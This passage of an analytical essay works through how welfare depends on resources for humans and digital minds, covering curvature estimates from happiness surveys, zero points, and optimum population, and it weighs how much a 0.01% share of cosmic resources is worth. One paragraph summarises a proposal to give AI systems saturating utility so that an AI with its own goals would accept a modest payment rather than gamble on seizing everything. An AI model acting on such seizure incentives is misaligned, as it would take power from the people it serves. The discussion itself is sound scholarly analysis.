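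The added constant doesn't change how the options rank when the same people exist in all of them, because every total goes up by the same Nk. If one option contains more people, its total goes up by more, so the constant can change the ranking.

Suppose there are enough resources to give 8 billion people 1,000 times x0 each, or 80 billion people 100 times x0 each. Welfare is 6.9 per person in the smaller population, for a total of 55 billion units, and 4.6 per person in the larger one, for a total of 368 billion. The total view therefore strongly favors the larger population. If the zero point is set 100 times higher, the smaller population has 2.3 units per person and a total of 18 billion, while everyone in the larger one is at zero. The total view now favors the smaller population, even though the resources and the difference between the two standards of living are the same. By comparison,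 the same shift lowered the human percentage in policy C by only four points.

Extending lives raises the same issue, because it adds years that wouldn't otherwise have been lived. In an example from Dupret and Plant, a person whose life is saved lives another 30 years at a satisfaction of 7 out of 10. This is worth 2 × 30 = 60 units with a neutral point of 5, and 150 with a neutral point of 2. The lowest and highest survey estimates of the neutral point would give 193 and 28.5. The value of a charity that saves lives, relative to one that makes lives more pleasant, could therefore vary nearly sevenfold depending on which survey a donor trusts.

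Hall and Jones asked how much the United States should spend on health, which adds years of life, and how much on everything else, which makes those years better. When they raised the value of a life in 2000 from $3 million to $5 million, the constant in their welfare function rose from 26.0 to 42.7. The best level of health spending in 2000 was then 28% of GDP, almost double the actual share. In their main case, the neutral level of consumption is inversely proportional to this constant, so it fell by about two-fifths as the best health budget grew much larger.

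The zero therefore matters more for what the other side does with the remaining 99.99% than for what humans get from their 0.01%. The smaller endowment could power about 4 × 10^25 digital minds at 20 watts each. If each has welfare slightly above zero, a total utilitarian should want as many as the power allows, or fewer and richer ones if that gives a greater sum. If each is slightly below zero, their total welfare is enormously negative, and it would be better to leave the power unused. Surveys and wages for risky jobs can't locate the zero for such minds, because that evidence comes only from humans.

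## How well the logarithm is supported, and what small departures from it do

Raising the zero point 100-fold lowers the value of a 0.01% share of the Sun's output by only four percentage points. The curvature η, which measures how fast extra resources lose value, matters far more. If η is 0.9 instead of 1, the share's value falls from 73% of full welfare to 38%. If η is 1.1, it rises to 95%.

### What a tenth does

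For any η other than 1, the fraction of full welfare that a share s provides is

w(s) / w(1) = [(sR/x0)^(1−η) − 1] / [(R/x0)^(1−η) − 1]

With the smaller endowment, 0.01% is 10^11 times the zero point and the whole is 10^15 times. At η = 0.9 the exponent is 0.1, and raising these multiples to that power gives 10^1.1, or 12.6, and 10^1.5, or 31.6. Subtracting 1 from each and dividing gives 11.6/30.6, so the 0.01% share is worth 38% as much as the whole. At η = 1.1 the exponent is −0.1 and the powers are 0.079 and 0.032. Subtracting 1 now gives two negative numbers, whose ratio is 0.921/0.968, or 95%.

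| Curvature η | Value of a 0.01% share, R = 10^15 | Value of a 0.01% share, R = 10^35 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 38% | 40% |
| 0.95 | 55% | 62% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 73% | 89% |
| 1.05 | 87% | 99% |
| 1.1 | 95% | 99.95% |
| 1.26 | 99.87% | over 99.9999% |

With η below 1, the fraction can never exceed s^(1−η), however large the endowment. For η = 0.9 and a 0.01% share, that limit is 40%, so humans would always miss at least 60% of the welfare they could have had. With η above 1, the fraction climbs towards 100% as the endowment grows. It also does so at exactly 1, the logarithmic case, but much more slowly.

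A larger endowment gives humans a stronger reason to want all of it rather than 0.01% if η is below 1, and a weaker reason if η is above 1. Suppose all the welfare functions have the same slope at the zero point, so that the first small improvement is worth the same under each. With η = 0.9, the gain from moving from 0.01% to everything is 190 units per person at the smaller endowment and 19,000 at the larger. With the logarithm (η = 1), the gain is 9.2 at both. With η = 1.1, it falls from 0.48 at the smaller endowment to 0.005 at the larger.

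The comparison with what the other side would lose is less sensitive to small departures from the logarithm. At η = 0.9, making the endowment 10^20 times larger multiplies each human's gain by 100 and the loss to a party with linear value by 10^20. An outsider who adds up everyone's welfare would therefore still prefer to leave humans with a small share of a large enough endowment, though humans deciding for themselves would have much less reason to be content with that share.

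### Whether welfare stops rising

Most of the evidence comes from surveys that ask people how happy or satisfied they are. If welfare is logarithmic and people report it accurately, their answers lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of income. The curve flattens at higher incomes if η is above 1 and steepens if η is below 1.

Several economists have claimed that satisfaction stops rising with income once people can meet their basic needs, usually at an income between $8,000 and $25,000 a year. Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, tested this with the Gallup World Poll, which asked people in 155 countries to place their lives on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best). GDP per person ranged from about $250 to $64,000. They found no plateau. Satisfaction rose by 0.25 standard deviations for each unit of log GDP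 per person among countries below $15,000, and by 0.67 among countries above it. A separate question about overall life satisfaction, with data from 86 countries, gave increases of 0.36 and 0.72.

They found much the same within countries. They compared households above and below $15,000 a year in 98 countries, and the line was steeper for the richer households in 61. The evidence is thin for the highest incomes. In their 2007 US poll, everyone with an income above $500,000 said they were very happy, but there were only eight such people.

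Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found that average day-to-day happiness also rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income. The study used phone prompts to collect 1,725,994 ratings of how 33,391 employed American adults felt at that moment. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why income inequality in America is hurting collective happiness* gives the income range as $10,000 to over $500,000 a year.

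This contradicted a 2010 study by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton, which found that mood stopped improving at around $75,000. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, reanalysed the phone data to find out why. The 2010 survey had asked yes-or-no questions, and most people gave the happiest possible answers, so it could detect degrees of unhappiness but not degrees of happiness. In the phone data, happiness stopped rising at about $100,000 for the least happy 15% to 20% of people. Among the happiest people, it rose faster above $100,000 than below it. The average follows a straight line partly because these two bends cancel out.

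The plateau may also depend on the country. In *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) used data from more than a million people in Germany, the UK and the US to fit models that don't assume any particular curve. Life satisfaction levelled off at household incomes of about €50,000 in Germany and £40,000 in the UK, adjusted for household size. They found no levelling off in the US, where Killingsworth's data come from.

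All of these studies compare richer people with poorer ones, but policy C makes everyone richer at once. If welfare depended only on a person's position among other humans, going from 0.01% of the endowment to all of it would add nothing. The economist Richard Easterlin raised this possibility in 1974, when he noticed that Americans hadn't become more satisfied as their country grew richer.

Most later studies disagree with him about growth. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling (2026), in *Economic development and emotional well-being*, used surveys from 33 European countries between 2006 and 2023 and found that log GDP per person was associated with higher life satisfaction and better everyday mood. They also cite a study of ten European countries by Easterlin and a co-author that found no significant long-run link. Their results provide little evidence about η, because they assumed the logarithm.

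### Estimates of the curvature

Ruling out a plateau still leaves many possible values of η, because even a function with a ceiling can keep rising slowly. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, estimated η directly from six surveys, with about 212,000 observations from more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. They kept only people aged 30 to 55, whose current income is a good guide to their usual income, and dropped the 5% with the highest incomes and the 5% with the lowest, relative to people in similar circumstances. They then found the η that best fitted reported happiness, after adjusting for work, education, marital status and other factors.

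The six estimates fell between 1.19 and 1.34. The combined estimate was 1.26, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.16 to 1.37. Taken individually, four of the six were not statistically distinguishable from 1.

The estimate of 1.26 assumes that each step on a happiness scale represents an equal amount of happiness, which may not be true. When experimenters asked people to rate the length of noises from 1 to 7, they rated the long noises too close together at the top of the scale. If people do the same with happiness, the true η is lower. Layard and colleagues found some sign of this in the German panel, where people's answers varied less from year to year at the happy end of the scale. Correcting for it lowered the estimate only to 1.24, but the correction assumes that true happiness fluctuates equally at every level, which nobody can check.

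Stevenson and Wolfers didn't estimate η, but their slopes imply a value. The slope of welfare against the logarithm of income x is proportional to x^(1−η). The geometric midpoint of the range below $15,000 is about $1,900, and that of the range above it is about $31,000, which is 16 times as much. For the slope to rise from 0.25 to 0.67 between those incomes, η must be about 0.65. The other question gives 0.75.

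With those values, 0.01% of the Sun's output would be worth 4% or 10% of full welfare, compared with 99.87% at η = 1.26. Rich countries also have better hospitals and governments than poor ones, so 0.65 is probably too low as a measure of what one person's extra resources do. Still, two respectable sources fall on opposite sides of η = 1.

The newest data on very rich people look roughly logarithmic, but they don't settle whether η is above or below 1 either. Killingsworth's *Money and Happiness* (2024) compared 33,269 Americans across a wide range of incomes with two wealthy groups. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires* describes these as 2,129 millionaires from around the world and 49 people from the Forbes list of the richest Americans. The Forbes group dates from 1983, and according to Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, each of them was worth more than $125 million.

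BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024) gives the study's scores on a 7-point scale and notes that Killingsworth published the study himself. People earning around $15,000 a year averaged just above 4, those earning around $100,000 averaged 4.6, and the wealthy averaged between 5.5 and 6. The gap between wealthy and middle-income people was nearly three times the gap between middle- and low-income people.

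Calculating η from that ratio requires guessing what the wealthy earn, because the figures for them are net worth. If low earners make $15,000 a year and middle earners $75,000, the ratio implies an η of about 0.7 if the wealthy make $1 million a year, just under 1 if they make $5 million (a 4% return on $125 million), and about 1.1 if they make $50 million.

This evidence doesn't prove that money causes happiness, since happier people may earn more and richer people differ in other ways. Layard and colleagues partly addressed this by following the same people over time in Germany and Britain. The effect of income fell by about a third in both countries, perhaps partly because of errors in measuring income, but the shape of the curve was similar. Lottery winners provide a cleaner test. Donnelly and colleagues describe a study of 137 people who had won about $200,000 on average. They were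 more stressed in the year of the win and only slightly better off psychologically two years later.

Economists can also estimate η from people's choices, without asking how they feel. They usually look at how much risk people take, because someone for whom extra dollars quickly lose value should pay a lot to avoid a gamble. Layard and colleagues reviewed such estimates and found a range from about 0 to over 10. Contestants on a game show took risks almost as if their welfare were linear in money, while buyers of insurance behaved as if η were more than 10. Explaining why shares have earned so much more than safe investments would take an η of about 30 or more.

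These numbers are hard to read as facts about how good people's lives are. If η were 10, doubling someone's resources would make one more dollar worth about 1,000 times less to them, and if η were 30, about a billion times less. Choices depend on how people judge the odds and how they expect to feel, and Kahneman found that people's forecasts of their feelings are often wrong. An estimate from risk-taking could therefore be the right one for predicting whether humans would gamble for the whole endowment, and still be a poor guide to how much winning it would improve their lives.

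### Beyond the range of the data

Incomes in Killingsworth's 2021 data span a factor of 50, or 1.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Incomes across the countries in the Gallup poll span 2.4 orders of magnitude. The range from the poorest country in the poll to someone with $5 million a year is 4.3, and including a billionaire with $40 million a year would bring it to 5.2. So even when we combine surveys that asked different people different questions, the evidence covers between three and five orders of magnitude, while the argument about small shares applies the logarithm across 15 or 35.

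The comparison between 0.01% and everything also lies entirely outside the data. If the zero point is about $500 a year, someone with $5 million a year is at 10^4 times that level. Even a 0.01% share would put people seven orders of magnitude above the $5 million level with the smaller endowment, and 27 with the larger one. η may not stay constant over such distances, since what people could buy with those resources would be very different from what anyone buys today.

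Better surveys of the same kind couldn't estimate η precisely enough. In the phone data, median happiness differs by only about five points out of 100 between people on $15,000 and people on $250,000. If welfare is exactly logarithmic, median happiness at about $61,000 should be halfway between those two levels. If η is 0.9 or 1.1, it should be about 0.2 points below or above that midpoint, respectively. With more respondents, researchers might detect a difference that small, but they couldn't separate it from a slight unevenness in how people use the scale.

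The scales also have a maximum score. BNN Bloomberg's figures for ordinary earners imply that each doubling of income adds about 0.2 points. At that rate, people would reach 7 out of 7 at a few hundred million dollars a year, and no answer could show higher welfare. Either welfare would stop rising there or people would change what they mean by 7. Only the first would mean that welfare has a ceiling, but the surveys can't distinguish the two.

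Estimates of η above 1 also imply, strangely, that there is a limit to the welfare that resources can provide. With η = 1.26, a person at 10^4 times the zero point already has 91% of that maximum. The richest people today would then be nearly as well off as resources could make them. Anyone who doubts this has a reason to doubt that 1.26 holds far outside the range of incomes used to estimate it.

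Shulman and Bostrom's "90+%" requires η to be at least about 1.06 with the Sun's output, and at least about 1.004 with the output of all reachable stars. The estimate by Layard and colleagues is well above both thresholds, while the values implied by the slopes between countries are well below them.

The logarithm also works poorly as a compromise between the two sides, because their effects are so unequal in size. Suppose half of humanity has η = 0.9 and the other half η = 1.1, and that we can add up their welfare in the units used above. At 1,000 times the zero point, their average welfare is 7.5 units, only 8% more than the 6.9 units the logarithm gives. At the scale of the Sun's output, the people with η = 0.9 account for almost all the welfare, and a 0.01% share provides 40% of the maximum, compared with 73% under the logarithm.

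The same arithmetic applies to one person who thinks the two values equally likely. That person's expected gain from having everything instead of 0.01% is the average of 190 and 0.48, or about 95 units, which is ten times what the logarithm implies. Choosing units that make the two functions agree at 100 times the zero point, roughly where the average American is today, lowers the expected gain to about 60.

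## Welfare functions for individual digital minds

The developers of a digital mind may be able to choose the shape of its welfare function, whereas economists have to infer the shape of human welfare from surveys and wages. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes that developers train AI systems to value each extra dollar less than the one before. A system that turned out to have goals of its own would then prefer a modest, reliable payment to a gamble on seizing everything. The proposal concerns what AI systems want rather than their welfare, but on some accounts of welfare, a being's life goes well to the extent that it gets what it wants. On those accounts, choosing what a digital mind wants would also mean choosing its welfare function.

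### Nine ways to get more from the same resources

Shulman and Bostrom list nine paths by which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. Several depend on what welfare consists of, which philosophers dispute. The main candidates are pleasure, the satisfaction of preferences, and objective goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, which improve a person's life whatever that person thinks of them.

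| Path | Why digital minds might do better than humans | Account of welfare it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductive capacity | Software copies quickly, so numbers can grow until hardware runs short | Any |
| Cost of living | Hardware and virtual goods may cost less than bodies, houses and transport | Any |
| Subjective speed | Fast hardware fits more experienced time into a calendar year | Any on which experienced time matters, above all pleasure |
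| Hedonic skew | Designers could leave out boredom and tolerance, so that good states last | Pleasure |
| Hedonic range | Pleasures could be more intense than any a human brain can produce | Pleasure |
| Inexpensive preferences | A mind could want only things that are easy to provide | Preference satisfaction |
| Preference strength | A mind could want things more strongly than humans do | Preference satisfaction, plus a way to compare strength between minds |
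| Objective goods and flourishing | A mind could have deeper knowledge, more friendships or longer projects | Objective goods, or fulfilling one's nature |
| Mind scale | Some size other than the human one could be more efficient | Any, if welfare depends on size in the right way |

The argument for hedonic range comes from evolution. An animal can lose all its future offspring by standing in a fire for a few moments, while no single meal matters nearly as much to its reproduction per second. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, and a designer could correct the imbalance. Mathers is sceptical in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*. He suspects that every mind capable of pleasure has the same maximum intensity of pleasure. He also worries that a mind that never tired of anything would repeat one pleasure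 forever. That might be an excellent life if only pleasure counts, but not if a good life needs a balance of different goods.

Most of these paths multiply the welfare that a mind gets from given resources, but leave open how its welfare would grow if it had more. A mind designed for permanent bliss on 20 watts would be a super-beneficiary even if a second 20 watts added nothing to its welfare. Speed and size bear most directly on the shape of the welfare function.

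### Efficiency and numbers

Mathers also objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two claims. They define a super-beneficiary as an unusually efficient individual, but the first path they describe is that digital minds could soon outnumber humans. A large population can have a great deal of total welfare even if none of its members is more efficient than a human. Mathers allows that the passage may be in the wrong place.

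He is right about the definition. If digital minds had human lives and used 100 watts each, 10^25 of them would get no more welfare per watt than eight billion humans. Fast copying affects how soon they could fill the available hardware. But the objection removes only one of the nine paths, and the other eight don't depend on there being many minds.

For someone who adds up welfare, it often doesn't matter whether there are many copies of a mind or one copy running faster. A thousand copies of a 20-watt mind use 20 kilowatts and together live a thousand years for each calendar year. One copy running a thousand times faster uses about the same power and also lives a thousand years. The single fast mind needs less memory, because according to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, doubling a mind's speed doubles its computing but not its memory.

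The difference between speeding up a mind and copying it matters a great deal on a person-affecting view. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an existing mind can benefit from running faster, whereas copying creates someone new. The difference also matters if the number of digital minds is fixed, because extra resources can then increase welfare only through each mind's own welfare function.

### Saturating welfare: wants that are cheap to meet

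Shulman and Bostrom's examples of preferences that take few resources to satisfy are wanting at least fourteen stars to exist and wanting someone to press a particular red button at least once. A mind with only these preferences needs enough power to keep running. Further resources would not benefit it and would be useful only for making more such minds.

Some philosophers would not count these wants because they exclude unreasonable preferences, such as those of a man obsessed with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. Shulman and Bostrom reply that designers could instead give digital minds more reasonable desires, for love, knowledge and achievement, and satisfy them in virtual reality with few resources. Basing welfare on desires also requires fewer assumptions about consciousness. Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, argues that if getting what one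 wants is good for a being, then some beings with no capacity for consciousness also have welfare.

A saturating function can reach its ceiling at very different levels of wealth. Forethought recommends the form

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly the value of more wealth runs out. With α = 0.01, an AI would prefer a 51% chance of about $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe, because $394 already provides 98% of the utility that any fortune could. With an α 10,000 times smaller, the payment would have to be $3.94 million. Next to either reference endowment, the two sums are equally negligible.

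*Can the AI be satisfied*, however, argues that combining a satiable preference with an insatiable one makes the whole insatiable, so a mind stops wanting more only if all its wants can be met. But even if a mind would always pursue more, the fraction of its welfare at stake could be tiny. Suppose there are eight billion such minds with the same zero point as humans. Each gets 1,000 units of welfare from easily met wants, and a remaining logarithmic want adds ln(x/x0). If they shared 0.01% of the smaller endowment equally, each would have 1,025 units, and if they shared all of it, 1,035. The small share would therefore give each mind 99% of the welfare it would get from an equal share of the whole endowment.

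### Logarithmic welfare: a human psychology in software

If a digital copy of a human lives a human-like life at human speed, it should have roughly a human welfare function, because it would inherit whatever makes extra wealth matter less to us, such as habit and boredom. This is an inference, and the human welfare function is itself uncertain.

Such a copy might need fewer resources to live. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, so each would need 1/120 as much energy as a human. Mathers notes that they give little evidence for low living costs beyond the falling price of hardware. With logarithmic welfare, a zero point 120 times lower adds ln 120, or about 4.8 units, at any level of resources. This matters a great deal near subsistence, where a human would starve on resources that let the copy live well.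 Among the rich, it doesn't affect who should get the next watt, because adding a constant doesn't change the gain from extra power.

### Linear welfare: buying time

A copy of a human psychology can escape the logarithm by spending its resources on speed. Suppose it uses power x and runs at k times human speed. In each calendar year it lives k subjective years, meaning stretches of life that feel like a year from the inside, and spends x/k on each. Its welfare per calendar year is

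w(x) = k · ln(x / (k·x0))

Running faster gives a digital mind more subjective years but leaves fewer resources for each one. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives ln(x/(k·x0)) = 1, so the best speed leaves each subjective year with e (about 2.72) times the zero-point resources. Welfare is then x/(e·x0), which is proportional to x. With 1,000 times the zero-point resources, the mind would have 6.9 units of welfare per calendar year at human speed and 368 units at 368 times human speed. Some people would turn down this exchange of one very good year for 368 modestly good ones, but they would have to think that the value of a life is something other than the sum of its moments.

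The mechanism works only while the cost of running a mind is proportional to its speed. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson says he expects this to hold at first. A brain is a vast number of slow cells working in parallel, and electronic circuits are far faster than cells, so thinking twice as fast should take about twice as much hardware. He thinks this holds up to perhaps a million times human speed, the same figure he gives in his book *The Age of Em*. Beyond that, each 1% of speed adds more than 1% to the cost, and the extra cost approaches infinity at a maximum of perhaps a billion times human speed. These are guesses about hardware that doesn't exist. If energy is the scarce resource, the linear range could end sooner, since today's processors use more energy per operation when they run faster.

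A 20-watt mind running at a million times human speed would use 20 megawatts. Eight billion such minds would use about 1.6 × 10^17 watts, which is roughly the sunlight that strikes the Earth and only two ten-billionths of the smaller endowment. Even if power use stayed proportional to speed up to a billion times human speed, they would use less than a millionth of that endowment. For a fixed number of minds, running them faster therefore stops increasing welfare in proportion to resources long before the resources run out.

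In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen doubts that an experience matters more merely because it feels longer, and names Shulman and Bostrom among those who rely on the idea. On one theory of felt duration, time seems to slow down when our thoughts speed up relative to events around us, but a pain is no worse just because the sufferer's other thoughts are moving quickly. On another, experience comes in separate moments, and time feels slower when there are more of them per second. If each moment lasts a fixed time and unconscious gaps separate them, packing them more tightly does add pain, but only until the gaps close. A mind that is conscious half the time could at most double its pain this way, far less than a factor of a million.

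Mogensen questions a thought experiment that many people find more convincing than any theory. A computer replays a recording of everything that happened in a woman's brain during her life, once in under an hour and once over decades. The argument is that both lives feel the same from the inside, so the pleasures in them must be worth the same. Mogensen replies that to say the lives feel the same, we need a way of matching moments in one with moments in the other. If we match them by clock time, the lives differ at almost every moment. If we match them by subjective time, we assume the conclusion. If any matching will do, a uniform pain lasting two seconds matches one lasting one second, though the longer pain is plainly worse.

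A mind running at a million times human speed would live 80 subjective years in 42 minutes. Uncomfortably, his view implies that its lifetime of pleasure would count for about as much as 42 minutes of ours. He doesn't claim to have proved this, only that anyone who thinks felt duration matters needs a theory on which it does. His argument is also limited to pleasant and unpleasant experiences. A fast mind would still finish more projects and learn more per calendar year, so the linear case may hold up better on accounts that value achievement and knowledge.

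### Faster or slower than linear: the size of a mind

A mind could also spend resources on becoming bigger. Suppose a mind that costs c to run has welfare proportional to c^β. A fixed budget pays for fewer minds as c rises, so total welfare is proportional to c^(β−1). If β is above 1, welfare grows faster than cost, and the best use of the budget is one giant mind. If β is below 1, the best use is a vast number of the smallest minds that have any welfare. Small departures from 1 again make a substantial difference. A mind that costs a million times more to run produces about four times as much welfare per unit of resources if β = 1.1, and about a quarter as much if β = 0.9.

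Shulman and Bostrom think it would be suspicious if human-sized minds were the most efficient at producing welfare, because that would require a threshold or a bend near our size in the curve relating size to welfare. Even if our size were the most efficient, our structure probably would not be. For example, much of the human cortex processes detailed vision, yet blind people are just as aware as sighted ones.

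On his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2015), Shulman worked out what different curves imply for animals, using neuron counts of 100,000 for an insect, 200 million for a chicken and 3 billion for a cow.

| Weight given to an animal | Insects equal to one chicken | Insects equal to one cow |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to neurons | 2,000 | 30,000 |
| Square root of neurons | 45 | 173 |
| Logarithm of neurons | 1.7 | 1.9 |

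The post gives 4.48 for the last figure, apparently from subtracting the two logarithms instead of dividing them. There are probably hundreds of thousands of ants and termites for each farmed land animal, so the insects outweigh the livestock by all three measures. The philosopher William MacAskill offered the logarithm as his best guess, but soon realised that it didn't fit his intuitions about insects well.

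A commenter on the post argued that welfare must instead grow faster than a mind's size, because taking a brain apart into single neurons destroys its value. Another replied that if a surgeon put half of someone's brain into a second body, the two resulting people might matter more than the original. Both could be right if a mind needs a minimum size to have any welfare and extra size then adds less and less. In that case, the most efficient mind would be not far above the minimum size.

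Evidence from biology supports the threshold more than any particular curve. In Rethink Priorities' *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn't Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight*, Adam Shriver found studies that link greater pain to larger brain regions and others that link it to smaller ones. He accepts that pain needs some minimum of processing, for example to represent the body and grade intensity. But bees, which have very few neurons, can play and solve problems flexibly, so the minimum could be low. This evidence covers only the range of animal brain sizes, so it can't show whether a mind a million times larger than ours would have more or less welfare per watt.

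### What experts expect

Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people for *Futures with Digital Minds* in February and March 2025. The respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and excluded any with much less capacity for welfare than a typical human.

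Respondents were asked to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system built by 2040. They then estimated what share of all digital welfare would, ten years later, belong to minds with more than 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare. The most common answer was 0% and the median was 7.5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 23.1%.

The sceptics thought such minds would be hard to build within ten years and of little commercial use. Some doubted that welfare rises in proportion to computing power, and others doubted that "1,000 times a human's capacity" means anything. Other respondents argued that fast hardware could fit more experience into the same amount of time, and that a few such minds would dominate the total if they existed at all. The last point is supported by a simple calculation. If every other digital mind had human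 capacity, one mind in 12,000 with 1,000 times that capacity would be enough to supply 7.5% of the total.

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who take digital minds seriously, and the ten-year horizon makes the answers a poor guide to the distant future. Capacity also differs from efficiency. A mind with 1,000 times human capacity that used 10,000 times the power would not be a super-beneficiary by Shulman and Bostrom's definition.

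### Dividing resources with a fixed number of digital minds

To see what each shape implies, suppose there are eight billion digital minds, as many as there are humans, and that nobody creates more. Both groups have the same zero point and the smaller endowment, and humans have logarithmic welfare in every case. Assume also that one unit of welfare counts the same in either group, which is a large assumption. An outsider who wants the greatest total welfare would divide the power so that one more watt adds the same amount of welfare to either group.

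| Digital welfare | Digital minds' share | Each human's welfare, and fraction of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Saturating (η = 2) | 0.000003% | 34.5 (100%) |
| Logarithmic | 50% | 33.8 (98%) |
| Linear up to a million times human speed, then logarithmic | 99.9999% | 20.7 (60%) |
| Linear without limit | All but 3 parts in 10^15 | 1.0 (3%) |
| Faster than linear (β = 1.1) | Practically everything, to one mind | Below zero |

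Digital minds whose welfare saturates would leave humans almost everything. Even if a unit of their welfare counted a million times as much as a unit of human welfare, they would get only 0.003% of the power.

With logarithmic welfare on both sides, the zero point has no effect on the division and only numbers and multipliers matter. If there are M digital minds and N humans, and each digital mind gets a times as much welfare as a human from the same proportional increase in resources, the humans' share is

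s = 1 / (1 + a·M/N)

The third row is a case of this formula with *a* equal to one million, because a mind at top speed lives a million subjective years in each calendar year. Humans get exactly 0.01%, as in policy C, when *a*·M/N is 9,999. This happens if there are as many digital minds as humans and they run 9,999 times as fast, or if there are 9,999 human-speed digital minds for each human. In either case, policy C is the total utilitarian's first choice. If Mogensen is right that speed doesn't multiply pleasure, *a* falls towards 1 and the split in the third row moves back towards half each.

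Under the last two shapes, the outsider would leave humans near or below subsistence, however large the endowment. If welfare grows faster than linearly, one mind would absorb the other digital minds' resources too, leaving them no better off than the humans. But these two shapes have the weakest support over such a range. Unless very large minds turn out to be efficient, there is no known mechanism by which a fixed number of minds could keep turning power into welfare at a constant rate up to the output of a star.

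## How copying, population growth and longer lives make total welfare linear

A fixed number of minds would eventually run out of ways to turn extra power into welfare at a constant rate. But if the number of minds can grow, total welfare will be proportional to resources even if each individual's welfare is logarithmic.

### The best number of lives

Suppose an endowment R supports a population in which each life uses c. Let c0 be one life's zero point, which is 100 watts for a human (x0 still stands for the combined need of all eight billion people). There are R/c lives, each with a welfare of ln(c/c0), so total welfare is

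W = (R/c) · ln(c/c0)

Raising c makes each life better but leaves room for fewer lives. A digital mind choosing how fast to run faces the same trade-off, with subjective years in place of lives, and the solution is the same: total welfare is greatest when ln(c/c0) = 1. The best c is therefore e times c0, or about 2.7 times the zero point. Each life then has exactly one unit of welfare, and the total is

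W = R / (e · c0)

If R doubles, twice as many people can live at the same standard, and total welfare doubles. With a fixed population of N, doubling R adds only N ln 2 to total welfare.

With the smaller endowment, eight billion people sharing everything would have a total welfare of 2.8 × 10^11 units. The population that maximizes total welfare, 2.9 × 10^24 people with 272 watts each, would have ten trillion times as much. With the larger endowment, the total for eight billion people is only 2.3 times as high, while the maximum total is 10^20 times as high.

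Total welfare is proportional to R at any fixed standard of living, even one far from the standard that maximizes the total. If everyone gets 10 times the zero point, the total is 63% of the maximum, and at 100 times, about where the average American is today, it is 13%. Even if a society insisted on the American standard for everyone, doubling its endowment would double its total welfare.

On the total view, doubling resources at least doubles the best achievable total welfare, however each person's welfare depends on resources. If resources R can support some population, then 2R can support two such populations side by side, which together are twice as good as one.

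### Other welfare functions

Economists call the search for the best number of people the problem of optimum population. Greaves, in *Optimum population size*, gives the general solution for a fixed stock of resources. She assumes that welfare w(c) always rises with c, rises more and more slowly, and is zero at some positive c0. Total welfare is then greatest when

w(c) = c · w′(c)

where w′(c) is the welfare that one more unit of resources would add to a life. Dividing both sides by c shows why. At the optimum, a life's average welfare per unit of resources equals what the next unit would add. Below that standard, extra resources do more good in existing lives, and above it they do more good in new ones.

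For the family of functions with curvature η, the best c is η^(1/(η−1)) times c0, and each life has 1/η units of welfare.

| Curvature η | Best resources per life, as a multiple of c0 | Welfare per life | Total welfare per c0 of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 2.7 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

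For a fixed population, raising η from 0.9 to 1.1 increased the value of a 0.01% share of the Sun's output from 38% to 95% of the value of the full output. Here the same change lowers total welfare by about a tenth. A 0.01% share is worth 0.01% of the full output for every η in the table.

Shulman and Bostrom imagine a zero point 120 times lower for digital minds. With a fixed population, this adds 4.8 units of welfare to each life. If the population can grow, it multiplies total welfare by 120, because the same power supports 120 times as many lives.

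Total welfare is highest with resources per person above bare survival only because a life with no resources has negative welfare, so each new person needs some resources just to reach zero. Commenters on *Logarithms and Total Utilitarianism*, a blog post that works through the logarithmic case, pointed out that if welfare is instead the square root of resources, total welfare is √(RN), which grows without limit as R is divided among more people. In practice, the minimum resources needed for a life would limit N, and total welfare would again be proportional to R.

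The values in the table's last column fall as η rises because the best standard of living moves towards the zero point. Dasgupta, in *Birth and Death*, says it has long been known that the stronger the aversion to risk and inequality, the closer the optimum comes to what the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the "hedonistic zero". Maskin, in *Commentary on Partha Dasgupta's Birth and Death*, doubts that either aversion belongs in the calculation. Dislike of inequality is a view about how to combine people's welfare, not a fact about anyone's own welfare, and choosing a population size involves no risk. If he is right, the curvatures of 10 or 30 that economists infer from insurance and share prices shouldn't be used to argue that the best lives are barely above zero.

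### The repugnant conclusion

Nearly all early economists who wrote about optimum population wanted the highest average welfare. Greaves credits Sidgwick with recognising and defending the total view, and the economists James Meade (in 1955) and Partha Dasgupta (in 1969) with building it into models. The best-known objection came later from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who called it the repugnant conclusion. For any population with excellent lives, the total view ranks some much larger population higher, even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

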